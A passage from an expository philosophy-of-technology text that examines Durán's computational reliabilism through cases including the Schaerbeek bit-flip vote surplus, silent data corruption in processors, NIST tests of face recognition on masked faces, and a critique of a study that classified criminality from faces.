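Repeating the search that led police to Robert Williams would not have improved it, because the face in the probe image would have been just as small. Other computer errors disappear when someone repeats the computation. Durán's anti-bad-luck condition distinguishes these one-off errors from lasting faults, so that people do not abandon a good algorithm because of one unlucky run.

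### The extra votes in Schaerbeek

In Belgium's federal election on 18 May 2003, people in many places voted by computer. A voting machine wrote each voter's choices on a magnetic card, which the voter put into an electronic ballot box. A PC at the polling station stored the votes in memory. When the station closed, its program went through the votes and increased the counters for each list and candidate.

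On the night of Belgium's elections of 18 May 2003, officials in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, noticed that one candidate had more personal votes than the candidate's whole list had votes, which is impossible. The official account is the Collège d'experts' *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003), by the panel that monitored electronic voting for Belgium's parliaments. Investigators traced the problem to a single polling station and recounted the magnetic cards from its ballot box. The recount removed the impossible result and showed that the candidate's total had been too high by exactly 4,096 votes.

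The surplus of 4,096 is 2¹². A computer stores a count as a row of bits, and if the thirteenth bit from the right flips from 0 to 1, the count rises by 4,096. Only 13 of the numbers from 1 to 8,191 are powers of two, so a surplus picked at random from that range would have about a 0.16 percent chance of being one.

The experts read the relevant source code and found no instruction that could have caused the surplus. They tested the PC's memory, closed the polling station again and simulated votes for that candidate alone, but the error did not come back. They concluded that a random bit flip was very probably the cause, though they did not find out what had flipped the bit. The evidence that a bit flipped is strong, but there is less evidence that it flipped at random rather than because of a weak memory chip, mainly two days of tests in which nothing went wrong.

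Officials caught the error because it was so large. If the fifth bit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 16 votes, and probably nobody would have noticed.

### Epistemic bad luck

Philosophers speak of *epistemic luck* when a belief is true by chance, as when a student who doesn't understand a maths problem guesses the right answer. Durán introduces the opposite, *epistemic bad luck*, in which a normally good process produces a false belief because of a temporary disruption. His example is a student who understands the subject but guesses wrong on one question. An algorithm's users have epistemic bad luck when a random fault in one run causes a misrepresentation, although the algorithm remains reliable.

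Suppose people run an algorithm at least twice under similar conditions, such as similar inputs, parameters and data configurations. If independent runs produce identical SIS-Errors, the probability that these outputs are instances of epistemic bad luck is negligible. The recurrence is therefore strong evidence that the error is systematic and not random.

From this, people know what to conclude if the error comes back. Durán also needs a rule for when it doesn't, because he lets users keep judging the algorithm reliable if they can reasonably identify the error as a random anomaly. He doesn't state how many runs without the error would make that reasonable.

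Even a truly random error can give people a reason to revise their judgement of a system, as happened in Schaerbeek. The case looks ideal for him, because the error was gone in the recount, which served as a second run, and the experts went on trusting the voting system. But they also noted that the software counted the votes only once and had no cross-check, so a random bit flip could get into the results. It is fair to call the flip bad luck, but the gap in the design was permanent and would have let the next flip through too.

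### How much one repetition proves

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of the evidence when an error recurs. In its odds form, the new odds of a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose that after a grave error, but before anyone repeats the run, the odds of a systematic fault are 1 to 100. Suppose also that a systematic fault would certainly produce the same wrong output again, while a random fault would do so with a probability of one in a million. That would be the figure if, for example, random faults spoiled one run in 10,000 and a spoiled run was equally likely to give any of 100 wrong outputs. If the error recurs, the new odds are

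(1 / 100) × (1 / 0.000001) = 10,000.

A single repetition has changed the odds from 100 to 1 against a systematic fault to 10,000 to 1 in favour. Even if the systematic fault showed up in only 5 percent of runs, the odds would be 500 to 1 in favour. Durán is therefore right that a repetition is strong evidence.

The one-in-a-million figure is the most doubtful part of the calculation, because it depends on the assumption that random faults have widely varying effects. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used to train AI models. Most of the bit-flip errors affected more than one bit, and the errors formed regular patterns instead of occurring independently. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) cites experiments in which radiation corrupted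 whole rectangular blocks of a chip's output. If some wrong outputs are much more common than others, a random fault is more likely to produce the same one twice. If the chance of that were one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a repetition would leave the odds at only 10 to 1.

A deterministic program always gives the same output from the same input and starting state, so any software error, trivial or grave, will recur when the run is repeated. Repeating the run can rule out a temporary hardware fault, but people who already know that the error is in the software learn nothing new from it.

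### Processors that are wrong only some of the time

Some errors are sporadic but have a lasting cause, which makes them hard to place in Durán's scheme. One of his examples of a random error is a *race condition*, in which a program's result depends on which of its parts happens to finish first. A race condition may spoil only one run in thousands, but it is a programming mistake that stays in the code until someone corrects it.

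Defective processors can behave in the same way. In *silent data corruption*, hardware computes a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022), the cause is often an internal defect in a part of the circuit that has no error-checking logic.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. A program that decompressed files checked each file's size first and skipped any file of size zero. It occasionally computed a size of zero for a file that was not empty, so files went missing from the database. The error appeared intermittently when users repeated the job on a cluster of machines. Engineers traced it to one machine, which had no errors in its logs, and even there it seemed sporadic.

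The pattern became clear only when the program ran on a single thread. The processor's core 59 gave 0 every time for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) lists other mistakes that were harder to spot, such as 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷.

Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of defective processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, which suggests a rate of very roughly one in a thousand. They stress that the failures were reproducible and orders of magnitude more common than models of random radiation errors predicted. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem at Google, including computational errors that manufacturing tests had missed. A trade article in Electronic Design, *How Multi-Stage Detection Prevents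 Silent Data Corruption in AI Processors*, cites an Alibaba figure of 361 defective parts per million, or about one in 2,800. These rates are hard to compare because they depend on how thoroughly each company looked for defects.

More recent measurements come from training large language models, which keeps thousands of GPUs busy for months. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They also cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption in GPUs accounted for 1.4 percent of those failures, or one known case about every eight days. Google reported one every week or two in its clusters.

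Engineers at ByteDance once started the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data, jumped in the first two runs. The third and fourth runs were normal. The loss jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different points than in the first two. The engineers suspected the hardware, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

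Durán's condition would have helped them little, because it requires identical errors. These errors happened at different points in the run, although they had one lasting cause. Someone who stopped after two normal runs might have attributed the first jumps to chance.

### How little a clean rerun proves

If a systematic fault appears in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability that it stays hidden through n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. A fault that appears in 5 percent of runs has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of staying hidden through ten runs. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

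Zheng and colleagues measured how often defective GPUs give wrong results. On each defective GPU, they reran the work that had triggered the alarm, in a set-up where a healthy GPU would give exactly the same bits every time. The share of reruns with a wrong result ranged from 100 percent to a millionth of a percent. The table applies the formula to several shares, including the lowest they found.

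| Share of runs in which the fault appears | Probability that ten reruns are all clean | Clean reruns needed to bring the probability of a hidden fault below 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.001 | 5 |
| 5 percent | 0.60 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 0.90 | 299 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.999 | About 30,000 |
| 0.000001 percent | 0.9999999 | About 300 million |

In Bayesian terms, ten clean reruns multiply the odds of a systematic fault that appears in 5 percent of runs by 0.60. If the odds were 1 to 100 before, they are now about 1 to 167. People who thought such a fault unlikely still think so, mostly because of their initial belief. If the odds were even, there is still about a 37 percent chance of a systematic fault. The same arithmetic limits what failure-free test drives can show about automated cars.

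The tests in Schaerbeek would probably have exposed a memory chip that failed half the time, but not one that failed once in ten thousand tests. The experts' conclusion is still reasonable, because such flips are well known and the code seemed sound, but the clean tests support it less than they might seem to.

Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU's defect visibly disturbs training in only 0.01 percent of runs, finding that GPU by ordinary software reruns would use nearly three times as much computing as training the whole model.

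A processor that passes its tests can also become defective later. At ByteDance, tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases, while about 40 percent appeared around a year after deployment. The sample is small and includes only defects that someone found, so faults that appear very rarely are probably under-represented.

### What the condition needs

To apply the condition, people need to know that the output is wrong. In Schaerbeek they knew because the total was impossible, and at Facebook engineers knew that the file was not empty. People usually trust a result more when a second run agrees with it, so a repeated wrong output looks like confirmation to anyone who doesn't know it is wrong. Core 59, for example, would have returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time.

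Engineers also need a run they can repeat exactly. Core 59 calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but not 1.1⁵³, so similar conditions would not have been enough to reproduce its error. In large training jobs, even healthy GPUs give slightly different results each time, because the order in which they add numbers varies and affects the rounding. ByteDance keeps that order constant and records the random choices. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01 percent and cut debugging time by 70 percent. However, closer monitoring can make errors harder to reproduce. The error rates of two defective GPUs fell when engineers added code to record intermediate results.

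The requirement that runs be independent is the hardest to interpret. Two runs on core 59 share the defect, so in one sense they are not independent. A run on a different core would have given the right answer, and someone might then have dismissed the original error as random. Engineers therefore need to rerun the computation on both the original machine and another one. If the error comes back only on the original machine, they should suspect that machine. If it comes back on the other machine too, they should suspect the program, the data or a design flaw that both machines share. If it comes back on neither, it was either a one-off or an intermittent fault that has not recurred.

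Repeating a computation on a second machine may not be enough to catch an error. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which describes a Google tool for finding bad processors, distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from *logic bugs*, which are flaws in the chip's design. Every chip of that design can repeat a logic bug, so the second machine sometimes needs a different model of processor.

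For simplicity, Durán at one point does not distinguish programming errors from bit flips. Here the difference affects what people should stop trusting. The fault in core 59 was a reason to replace the processor, but not to doubt the decompression program on other machines.

People can use the condition to diagnose an error only after it has happened, but the diagnosis may prevent later errors, as when a company withdraws a faulty processor. The condition is easy to apply when people have kept the inputs and the fault shows up often. When a fault is rare and intermittent, they can confirm that an error is systematic if the same error recurs, but they cannot establish that it was random in any practical number of runs.

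### Checks that catch errors earlier

Engineers can also repeat a computation before anyone relies on the result. In *redundant execution*, two processors do the same work and the system raises an alarm if their answers differ. The system doesn't need to know the right answer, because if the two differ, at least one is wrong. With three processors, the system can use the majority answer. If each processor has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and their faults are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion.

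Redundant execution works well against random faults and isolated defects, but it takes two or three times as much computing. It also fails when all the copies have the same fault, as identical backups can.

*Error-correcting codes* need fewer resources. They store extra bits with each piece of data so that the hardware can detect and often repair a flipped bit. Such a code would probably have corrected a single flipped bit in the Schaerbeek PC's memory. It would not have helped with core 59, because it protects stored data and core 59 got the arithmetic wrong before the result was stored.

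*Checksums* can cover some arithmetic as well. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) mentions their use in multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a computer multiplies A by B to get C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50).

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row (4 6) by B gives (62 72). If C is right, its columns must add up to 62 and 72, and they do. If a flipped bit turns 43 into 59, the first column adds up to 78 instead of 62, revealing the error. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications and the check takes only about n² more, so it adds relatively little work for large matrices. It can miss errors that cancel out within a column, and it doesn't detect wrong numbers entered into A.

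Companies also test processors on problems whose answers they already know. Meta mainly uses short tests that run alongside a machine's normal work and longer tests that run while the machine is out of service. Meta (2022) recommends both for large fleets. Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale* reports that the short tests would find 70 percent of the corruptions within 15 days and that the rest require the longer tests, which each machine undergoes about every six months. Standard tests seem to do worse on GPUs. At ByteDance they missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices, because many defects appear only with particular operations and data. The company now replays the exact job that failed and looks for the point where a suspect GPU's results differ from a healthy one's.

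A recount is the counterpart in elections. It worked in Schaerbeek because the magnetic cards recorded the votes separately from the PC's memory, so the recount did not rely on the corrupted total.

Recounts cannot correct errors made before votes are recorded. In June 2024, at least 2,171 people in Belgium got the wrong electronic ballots, according to The Brussels Times' *'Not ruled out' that errors in electronic voting impacted Belgian election results*. Several minors, who were entitled to vote only for the European Parliament, said the system had also let them vote in the federal and regional elections. In many polling stations, the number of votes did not match the number of voters, so experts concluded that the problem was widespread.

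A party that had lost a seat by fewer than 13 votes asked for a recount. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Elections* reports that the Flemish Parliament refused, on the advice of a committee that found too little evidence that a recount would be more accurate. The committee's doubt was reasonable, since a recount would presumably have included the same invalid votes, which nobody could have identified because the ballot was secret.

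## Masked faces and reliability under stated conditions

In the spring of 2020, millions of people began wearing face masks in public. Face recognition software that had worked well a month earlier now had to identify people from little more than their eyes and foreheads, although nobody had changed its code. Durán uses this example to introduce conditional reliability, his condition for reliability indicators that are adequate in some circumstances and not in others. The example is useful because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured how much worse the software became.

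### What NIST measured

NIST tested programs that compare two photos and decide whether they show the same person, as an automatic border gate does with a traveller's face and passport photo. The program gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. Besides false matches, it can produce *false non-matches*, where it fails to match two photos of the same person. A higher threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

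In the first study, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) ran 89 pre-pandemic algorithms on 6.2 million images of a million people. They compared photos from applications for immigration benefits with photos of travellers entering the United States. They used software to draw masks on the travellers' photos so that they could test the same photo with and without a mask.

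With the threshold set to allow one false match per 100,000 impostors, the best algorithms failed to recognise about 0.3 percent of travellers without masks and about 5 percent of those wearing a mask that hid around 70 percent of the face. Other algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1 percent of unmasked faces failed on between 20 and 50 percent of masked ones. In slides from the project, NIST (2020) contrasts an algorithm whose failure rate rose from 0.4 to 2.4 percent with one whose rate rose from 1 to 43 percent.

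*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms in November. The table shows how the mask's position and shape affected the false non-match rate in the two studies. The first three rows give the increase over bare faces for the median algorithm.

| Mask | Algorithms from before mid-March 2020 | Later algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Below the nose | About 10 times | About 6 times |
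| Over the nose, as people usually wear it | About 25 times | About 20 times |
| Up to just below the eyes | About 36 times | About 30 times |
| Wide mask compared with a rounder one | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |

Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with light-blue and white ones, and Ngan and colleagues do not know why.

Some developers cut their failures on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten, but the median fell by only about 25 percent, and many new algorithms still missed 10 to 40 percent of masked travellers. The best ones missed 2.4 to 5 percent, about the same as the best algorithms had missed on bare faces in mid-2017.

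Digital masks are a simplification, because a real mask can fit badly or upset the camera's exposure. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* describes a US Department of Homeland Security test of real masks on 582 volunteers. Masks lowered the median system's match rate from 93 to 77 percent, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races*, though the best system still reached 96 percent. Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* reports that only one error in four in the department's 2021 test arose in matching, and more arose while the system was taking the photo. NIST's figures therefore probably understate how often a whole system fails.

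### Which errors could be grave at a border

A false non-match at a border usually means that a traveller has to wait for an officer, which is a significant nuisance when it happens to 43 travellers in 100. Travellers can often correct the error by trying again, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm systematically fails on masks.

A false match is more dangerous because it lets someone enter on another person's passport. Durán expects masks to make SIS-Errors more likely at borders, but the tests only partly support him. When only the traveller wore a mask, false matches usually became slightly rarer, presumably because a mask makes a face look less like any bare face, including a stranger's. NIST concluded that masks did not undermine this aspect of security.

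When both photos showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. Both photos could show masks at an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and recognises them by that photo at the gate. NIST also mentions phones, which a stranger could unlock far more easily if the owner had worn a mask in the saved picture. A false match rate of one in 100,000 could rise to one in 1,000, so a gate would still reject 99.9 percent of impostors. Of the errors in the two studies, these false matches come closest to SIS-Errors.

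The distinction also affects what an officer should believe. Suppose that one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, that the false match rate is one in 100,000, and that an algorithm rejects 1 percent of honest travellers without masks and 43 percent with them. About one rejected traveller in 11 is an impostor without masks, but only about one in 430 with masks, so a rejection is then very weak evidence. Impostors remain extremely rare among accepted travellers, at about one in 57 million with masks and one in 99 million without. An officer should therefore stop drawing conclusions from rejections when travellers wear masks, but can still rely on acceptances. A single overall assessment of the algorithm's reliability would hide this difference.

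### Suspending a judgement and revoking it

Durán imagines an algorithm to show how an indicator can stop supporting trust in a new setting. The algorithm uses a method, M, that measures the distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jawline and turns them into a facial signature. The indicator is that the algorithm uses M and that nothing covers the face. Once travellers wear masks, the second condition is false, and people can no longer cite the indicator as a reason to trust the output. They can cite a new indicator if developers replace M with a method, N, that handles covered faces as well as every case M handled.

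Durán is inconsistent about what people should do in the meantime. He first advises them to revoke their assessment when the conditions fail, but shortly afterwards says conditional reliability lets them "suspend, rather than revoke" it. He must mean the second, since otherwise he would be agreeing with Humphreys. Durán compares the algorithm with eyesight that identifies barns reliably on a clear day but not in fog. Someone who can't make out a barn in fog waits for the fog to lift and doesn't conclude that she has bad eyes.

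If a border agency had only suspended its judgement in 2020, it could have resumed using the same software on bare faces when the masks came off, without the fresh evidence it would have needed had it revoked that judgement. NIST's results favour suspension, because the algorithms that failed on masked faces still worked as well as before on bare ones.

But defenders of any algorithm could use conditional reliability to excuse each grave error, by declaring afterwards that the algorithm is reliable except in cases like that one. To prevent this, people need to state the conditions before the error, and in terms that someone can check without already knowing whether the output is right. An officer can check that a traveller is not wearing a mask, but an officer who could check that the traveller is not an impostor resembling the passport holder would not need the software. Durán does not impose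 these requirements, but without them his condition seems to rule out no algorithm.

### The range of cases

Stating conditions in advance means choosing the range of cases over which to measure reliability, which raises the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman, Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and correctly believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The process that produces her belief can be described as visual, as judging trees by their leaves, or as classifying trees behind a solid obstruction, since the window pane is one. The last kind of process is generally unreliable, because most solid obstructions are not transparent. A reliabilist has to say which description to use when assessing the reliability of the process behind Smith's belief.

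Conee and Feldman require an answer to be principled, so that nobody picks a description case by case to get the verdict they want. It must also give plausible verdicts and base them on reliability, without bringing in some other standard of good evidence. They think the prospects for such an answer are "worse than bleak".

They treat it as a further problem to say which situations count once we have settled on a description. Masks show how much depends on this. If u is the false non-match rate on bare faces, k the rate on masked faces and m the share of travellers in masks, the overall rate is

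(1 − m) × u + m × k.

If u is 1 percent and k is 43 percent, the overall rate is 1.004 percent when one traveller in 10,000 wears a mask, 22 percent when half do, and 43 percent when all do. In the first case, the masked faces barely affect the overall rate. The algorithm treats each kind of face the same way in all three cases, so a frequentist would be reporting a change in the travellers as a change in the algorithm.

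One response is to measure reliability only over cases close to the one at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this *local* reliability, in contrast to *global* reliability across all or many uses. Stefan Buijsman defends a local view using examples from machine learning. Grote and colleagues summarise his view as saying that a belief can come from a reliable process even if the process is reliable only for inputs similar to the actual one. The range of similar inputs has to be wide enough that the actual input does not lead to a correct output by accident. On this view, an image recogniser can justify beliefs about ordinary photographs even if it gives absurd answers for pictures of random dots.

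Buijsman's answer fits the masks well, but it depends on a measure of similarity. To a person, a red mask and a blue one are the same obstacle, yet some algorithms do noticeably worse with the red one. The measure therefore has to reflect how the algorithm processes faces, which its users do not know. Testing can partly make up for this, but only for differences that somebody thinks to test. NIST, for example, found through testing that mask colour matters, but did not explain why.

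The narrowest range is not always the best one to use. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that which is more reliable, a doctor or a diagnostic system, can depend on whether we look at the whole population, the local community or patients with one disease. Suppose a system diagnoses 96 percent of 10,000 patients correctly and doctors 94 percent, but among 500 patients with a rare condition, the system diagnoses 70 percent correctly and doctors 90 percent. Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of description, and concludes that a doctor cannot yet use computational reliabilism to decide between their own diagnosis and the system's when the two disagree.

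That seems too pessimistic for this example. A doctor who knows that her patient has the rare condition should use the figures for those 500 patients, because they reflect a relevant fact that the overall figures don't. Hatherley's point is stronger when the groups are so small that their figures are mostly noise. If the comparison were based on five patients instead of 500, it would be hard to say whether the doctor should use it.

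Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is not enough to make an algorithm trustworthy. He holds that users must be able to know that its outputs are correct, which requires the outputs to remain correct under modest changes in the circumstances. This is the safety condition applied to data. In his example, drawn from research on software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, a hospital trains a model on X-rays of healthy patients from one collection and infected patients from another. The model learns to tell the collections apart, partly by the space above the patient's shoulders. It does very well in tests but worse elsewhere.

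Durán could answer that the X-ray model is reliable on condition that the pictures come from the same two collections. That would be true, but the hospital couldn't have stated the condition, because it did not know that the model relied on the space above the shoulders. People can state the conditions of an algorithm's reliability only if they know something about what its success depends on, and computational reliabilism was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The border agencies did not have this problem, because anyone could guess that covering a face would matter.

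### After the algorithm changes

Durán's method N is supposed to do everything that M did and also handle masked faces. But updating a machine learning system does not always preserve what it already did well. Hatherley cites evidence that adding data to a training set can lower overall accuracy, and that even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

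He calls one consequence *update opacity*, which occurs when experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and get two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better. If two hospitals update their copies separately, the copies can also disagree, so one copy's record is weaker evidence about the other.

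Updating the system also creates a problem for the people who work with it, because they have learned when to trust the old version. Hatherley cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which updates made teams of people and software perform worse until the people adjusted. An update can therefore make the software reliable again but temporarily make the larger process, which includes its users, less reliable.

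Conditional reliability therefore requires developers who extend an algorithm to new conditions to show that it still works under the old ones. NIST tested this for masks by running every new algorithm on both masked and unmasked faces. Such a test doesn't remove update opacity, because it doesn't explain why a particular output changed, but it would show whether an algorithm had improved on masked faces by getting worse on unmasked ones.

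### Putting the condition into practice

The simplest way to apply the condition is to declare a *domain of use*, the inputs for which the developers have evidence, and exclude other inputs. A border agency could ask travellers to take off their masks, which restores the original conditions. Ngan and colleagues also consider asking travellers to pull the mask below the nose briefly. By their figures, the median later algorithm would still produce about six times as many false non-matches as on a bare face.

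A machine can also check the conditions. Ngan and colleagues sketch a design in which a mask detector first checks each photo. If both photos show bare faces, the program compares whole faces, and otherwise it compares only the region around the eyes. This design is roughly Durán's method N.

A mask detector finds only masks, while *out-of-distribution detection* covers methods that flag any input unlike the training data. A typical detector of this kind turns an input into a list of numbers, measures how far that list is from those of the training examples, and flags the input if the distance exceeds a limit. Engineers might set the limit so that the detector flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs. A lower limit catches more strange inputs but raises more false alarms.

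After an alarm, the system can *abstain*, meaning it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. Some face recognition programs already do something like this. Ngan and colleagues note that a program may reject a photo without extracting features from it, and that some programs failed to process nearly all masked faces. A program that rejects every masked face follows Durán's condition, even though its false non-match rate makes it look useless.

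Suppose that impostors make a million attempts to pass gates that compare a check-in photo with a new one, and that both photos show masks in 200,000 of them. If the false match rate is one in 1,000 for those pairs and one in 100,000 for the rest, the gates let in about 200 + 8 = 208 impostors. Now add a detector that flags 95 percent of the masked pairs and 1 percent of the others, and assume that the officers who check the flagged pairs make no mistakes. The gates still handle 10,000 masked pairs, with about 10 false matches, and 792,000 others, with about 8, so the total falls from 208 to 18.

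The drawback is that officers have to examine 198,000 of the million attempts. If honest travellers wear masks as often, officers will also have to check nearly a fifth of them. Abstention works only where someone can take over and there is enough time to do so.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* limits how often the system may be wrong, rather than checking whether an input is strange. The system gives a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer with a probability that the system's designers choose. For a pair of photos, the set can be "same person", "different people" or both, and giving both amounts to abstaining.

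The designers first hold back n examples with known answers that they have not used for training. For each example, they calculate a score that is high when the right answer fits the model's prediction badly. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the system includes in its output every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. With 999 examples and an α of 5 percent, k is 950.

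The guarantee holds if the old examples and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Leaving ties aside, the right answer's score for the new input is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set contains the right answer. The argument does not depend on how the model works, so it holds for opaque models too.

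Masks destroyed exchangeability. If the designers collected their examples in 2019 and the new photo is from May 2020, the order of arrival is not arbitrary, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average. Suppose that 2 percent of travellers wear masks, and that the sets contain the right answer for 96 percent of bare faces but only 46 percent of masked ones. The average is 0.98 × 96 + 0.02 × 46 = 95 percent, which meets the guarantee. An SIS-Error can be among the permitted 5 percent of errors, and the method does nothing to limit how serious those errors are.

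Designers can reduce this problem by calibrating masked faces separately, if they have enough masked examples. For k to be no larger than n, n must be at least 1/α − 1, so an error rate of one in 1,000 requires 999 examples and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer, the system can guarantee the error rate only by including every possible answer, which gives the officer no information.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

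All of this assumes that someone or something notices when the conditions fail. Durán tells people to suspend their judgement when that happens, but nobody can deliberately suspend a judgement because of a change she hasn't noticed. A reliabilist might deny that this matters, since on an externalist theory like Durán's, a belief can lose its justification when the circumstances change, even if the believer doesn't notice. But as a rule for users, conditional reliability can prevent errors only if the change is visible to them.

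Masks were an easy change to notice. Agencies did not need to wait for NIST's July results before suspending judgement, because the earlier tests on bare faces gave no reason to trust the algorithms on masked ones. Other changes are much harder to notice. Hatherley describes a hospital that sees a different pattern of diseases as its neighbourhood gentrifies and its patients become richer. He also imagines a celebrity whose diagnosis with a rare condition prompts many more people to see a doctor. No single patient looks unusual in either case, so a detector that examines one input at a time would miss the change. The hospital would have to monitor the mix of patients and check a sample of diagnoses against what later turned out to be true.

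A detector also makes errors, some of which may be rare and grave. In the airport example, 10 of the remaining 18 false matches involved masks that the detector missed. That figure assumes that the detector's misses are independent of the matching program's mistakes. If the detector missed the masks in half of the 200 dangerous matches, perhaps because those masks had a printed nose and mouth, 108 impostors would get through instead of 18. The witness who repeated the software's error in Robert Williams's case failed as a check for a similar reason.

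An imperfect detector is still useful if it fails on different cases from the program it guards, so this does not lead to an endless series of detectors checking detectors. False alarms may be the bigger problem when the change is rare. If only ten travellers in 100,000 wear masks, a detector that flags 1 percent of bare faces produces about 1,000 false alarms for every nine or ten correct ones. Staff who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false will probably start to wave people through.

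Engineers can measure a detector's miss rate by giving it inputs it should flag. As with faulty processors, about 3,000 independent tests without a miss make a miss rate above one in 1,000 implausible, but only for the kinds of input tested. Developers could have included masks in their tests in 2019, since people already wore them in hospitals and polluted cities. Yet when NIST published its first study of how masks affect face recognition, it knew of no earlier test that was large, independent and public.

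## Predicting criminality from faces and replacing a wrong ground for trust

Before the pandemic, a face recognition program's accuracy on bare faces was a good reason to trust it on such faces. But an accuracy figure can also be what Durán calls an incorrect indicator, a reason for trust that is bad under any conditions. His example is a study in which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program to tell criminals from other people by their faces.

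### How Wu and Zhang tested their classifiers

Wu and Zhang's *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) contains the original study and their later reply to critics. They gathered 1,856 ID-style photos of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They took 1,126 from the internet and labelled those men non-criminals. The other 730, labelled criminal, came from police authorities. Police had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, so the criminal label did not always mean a conviction.

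Wu and Zhang cropped the photos to the face, converted them to grey images of 80 by 80 pixels and evened out the brightness. They trained four kinds of classifier, of which the most accurate was a convolutional neural network, which learns from examples to recognise features in images. They divided the photos into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The network classified 89.51 percent of the photos correctly, whereas labelling every man a non-criminal would have been correct for 60.7 percent.

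As a control, Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the classifiers again. Accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training examples. They also concluded that only a real difference between the two groups of faces could explain the original result. But random labels break every connection between label and photo, including any between the label and where the photo came from. A network that recognised police photos by some quirk would also have done well with the real labels and no better than chance with random ones.

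A feature-selection program then picked out the parts of the face that best separated the two groups. On average in Wu and Zhang's table, the upper lip was 19.6 percent more curved in the criminal set, the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was 23.4 percent smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were 5.6 percent closer together. (They swap the first two percentages in their text.) They also found that the non-criminal faces varied less than the criminal ones, and called this a "law of normality" for non-criminals. However, photos that companies take for their websites might vary less than photos from many different police forces, so the pattern could come from the photos rather than the men.

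Durán writes that the network was correct about 95 percent of the time. He takes this figure from the study's *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.954, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen photo of a criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen photo of a non-criminal. Accuracy also depends on the score developers choose as the threshold for labeling someone a criminal.

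Suppose three criminal photos score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-criminal photos score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a criminal photo with a non-criminal one, and the criminal photo scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. But with a threshold of 0.5, the program gets two of the six photos wrong, so its accuracy is 67 percent. In Wu and Zhang's study, mistaking the AUC for accuracy would make the number of misclassified photos appear to be about 93 instead of about 195.

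### What the critics found

Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a 2017 course, offers a simpler explanation of the result. It points out that people choose website photos, but not police photos, to make a good impression. When someone smiles, the upper lip straightens and the corners of the mouth spread. The network may therefore have learned to tell faintly smiling men from unsmiling ones. The average faces that Wu and Zhang generated fit this explanation, since the criminal ones seem to frown and the others to smile.

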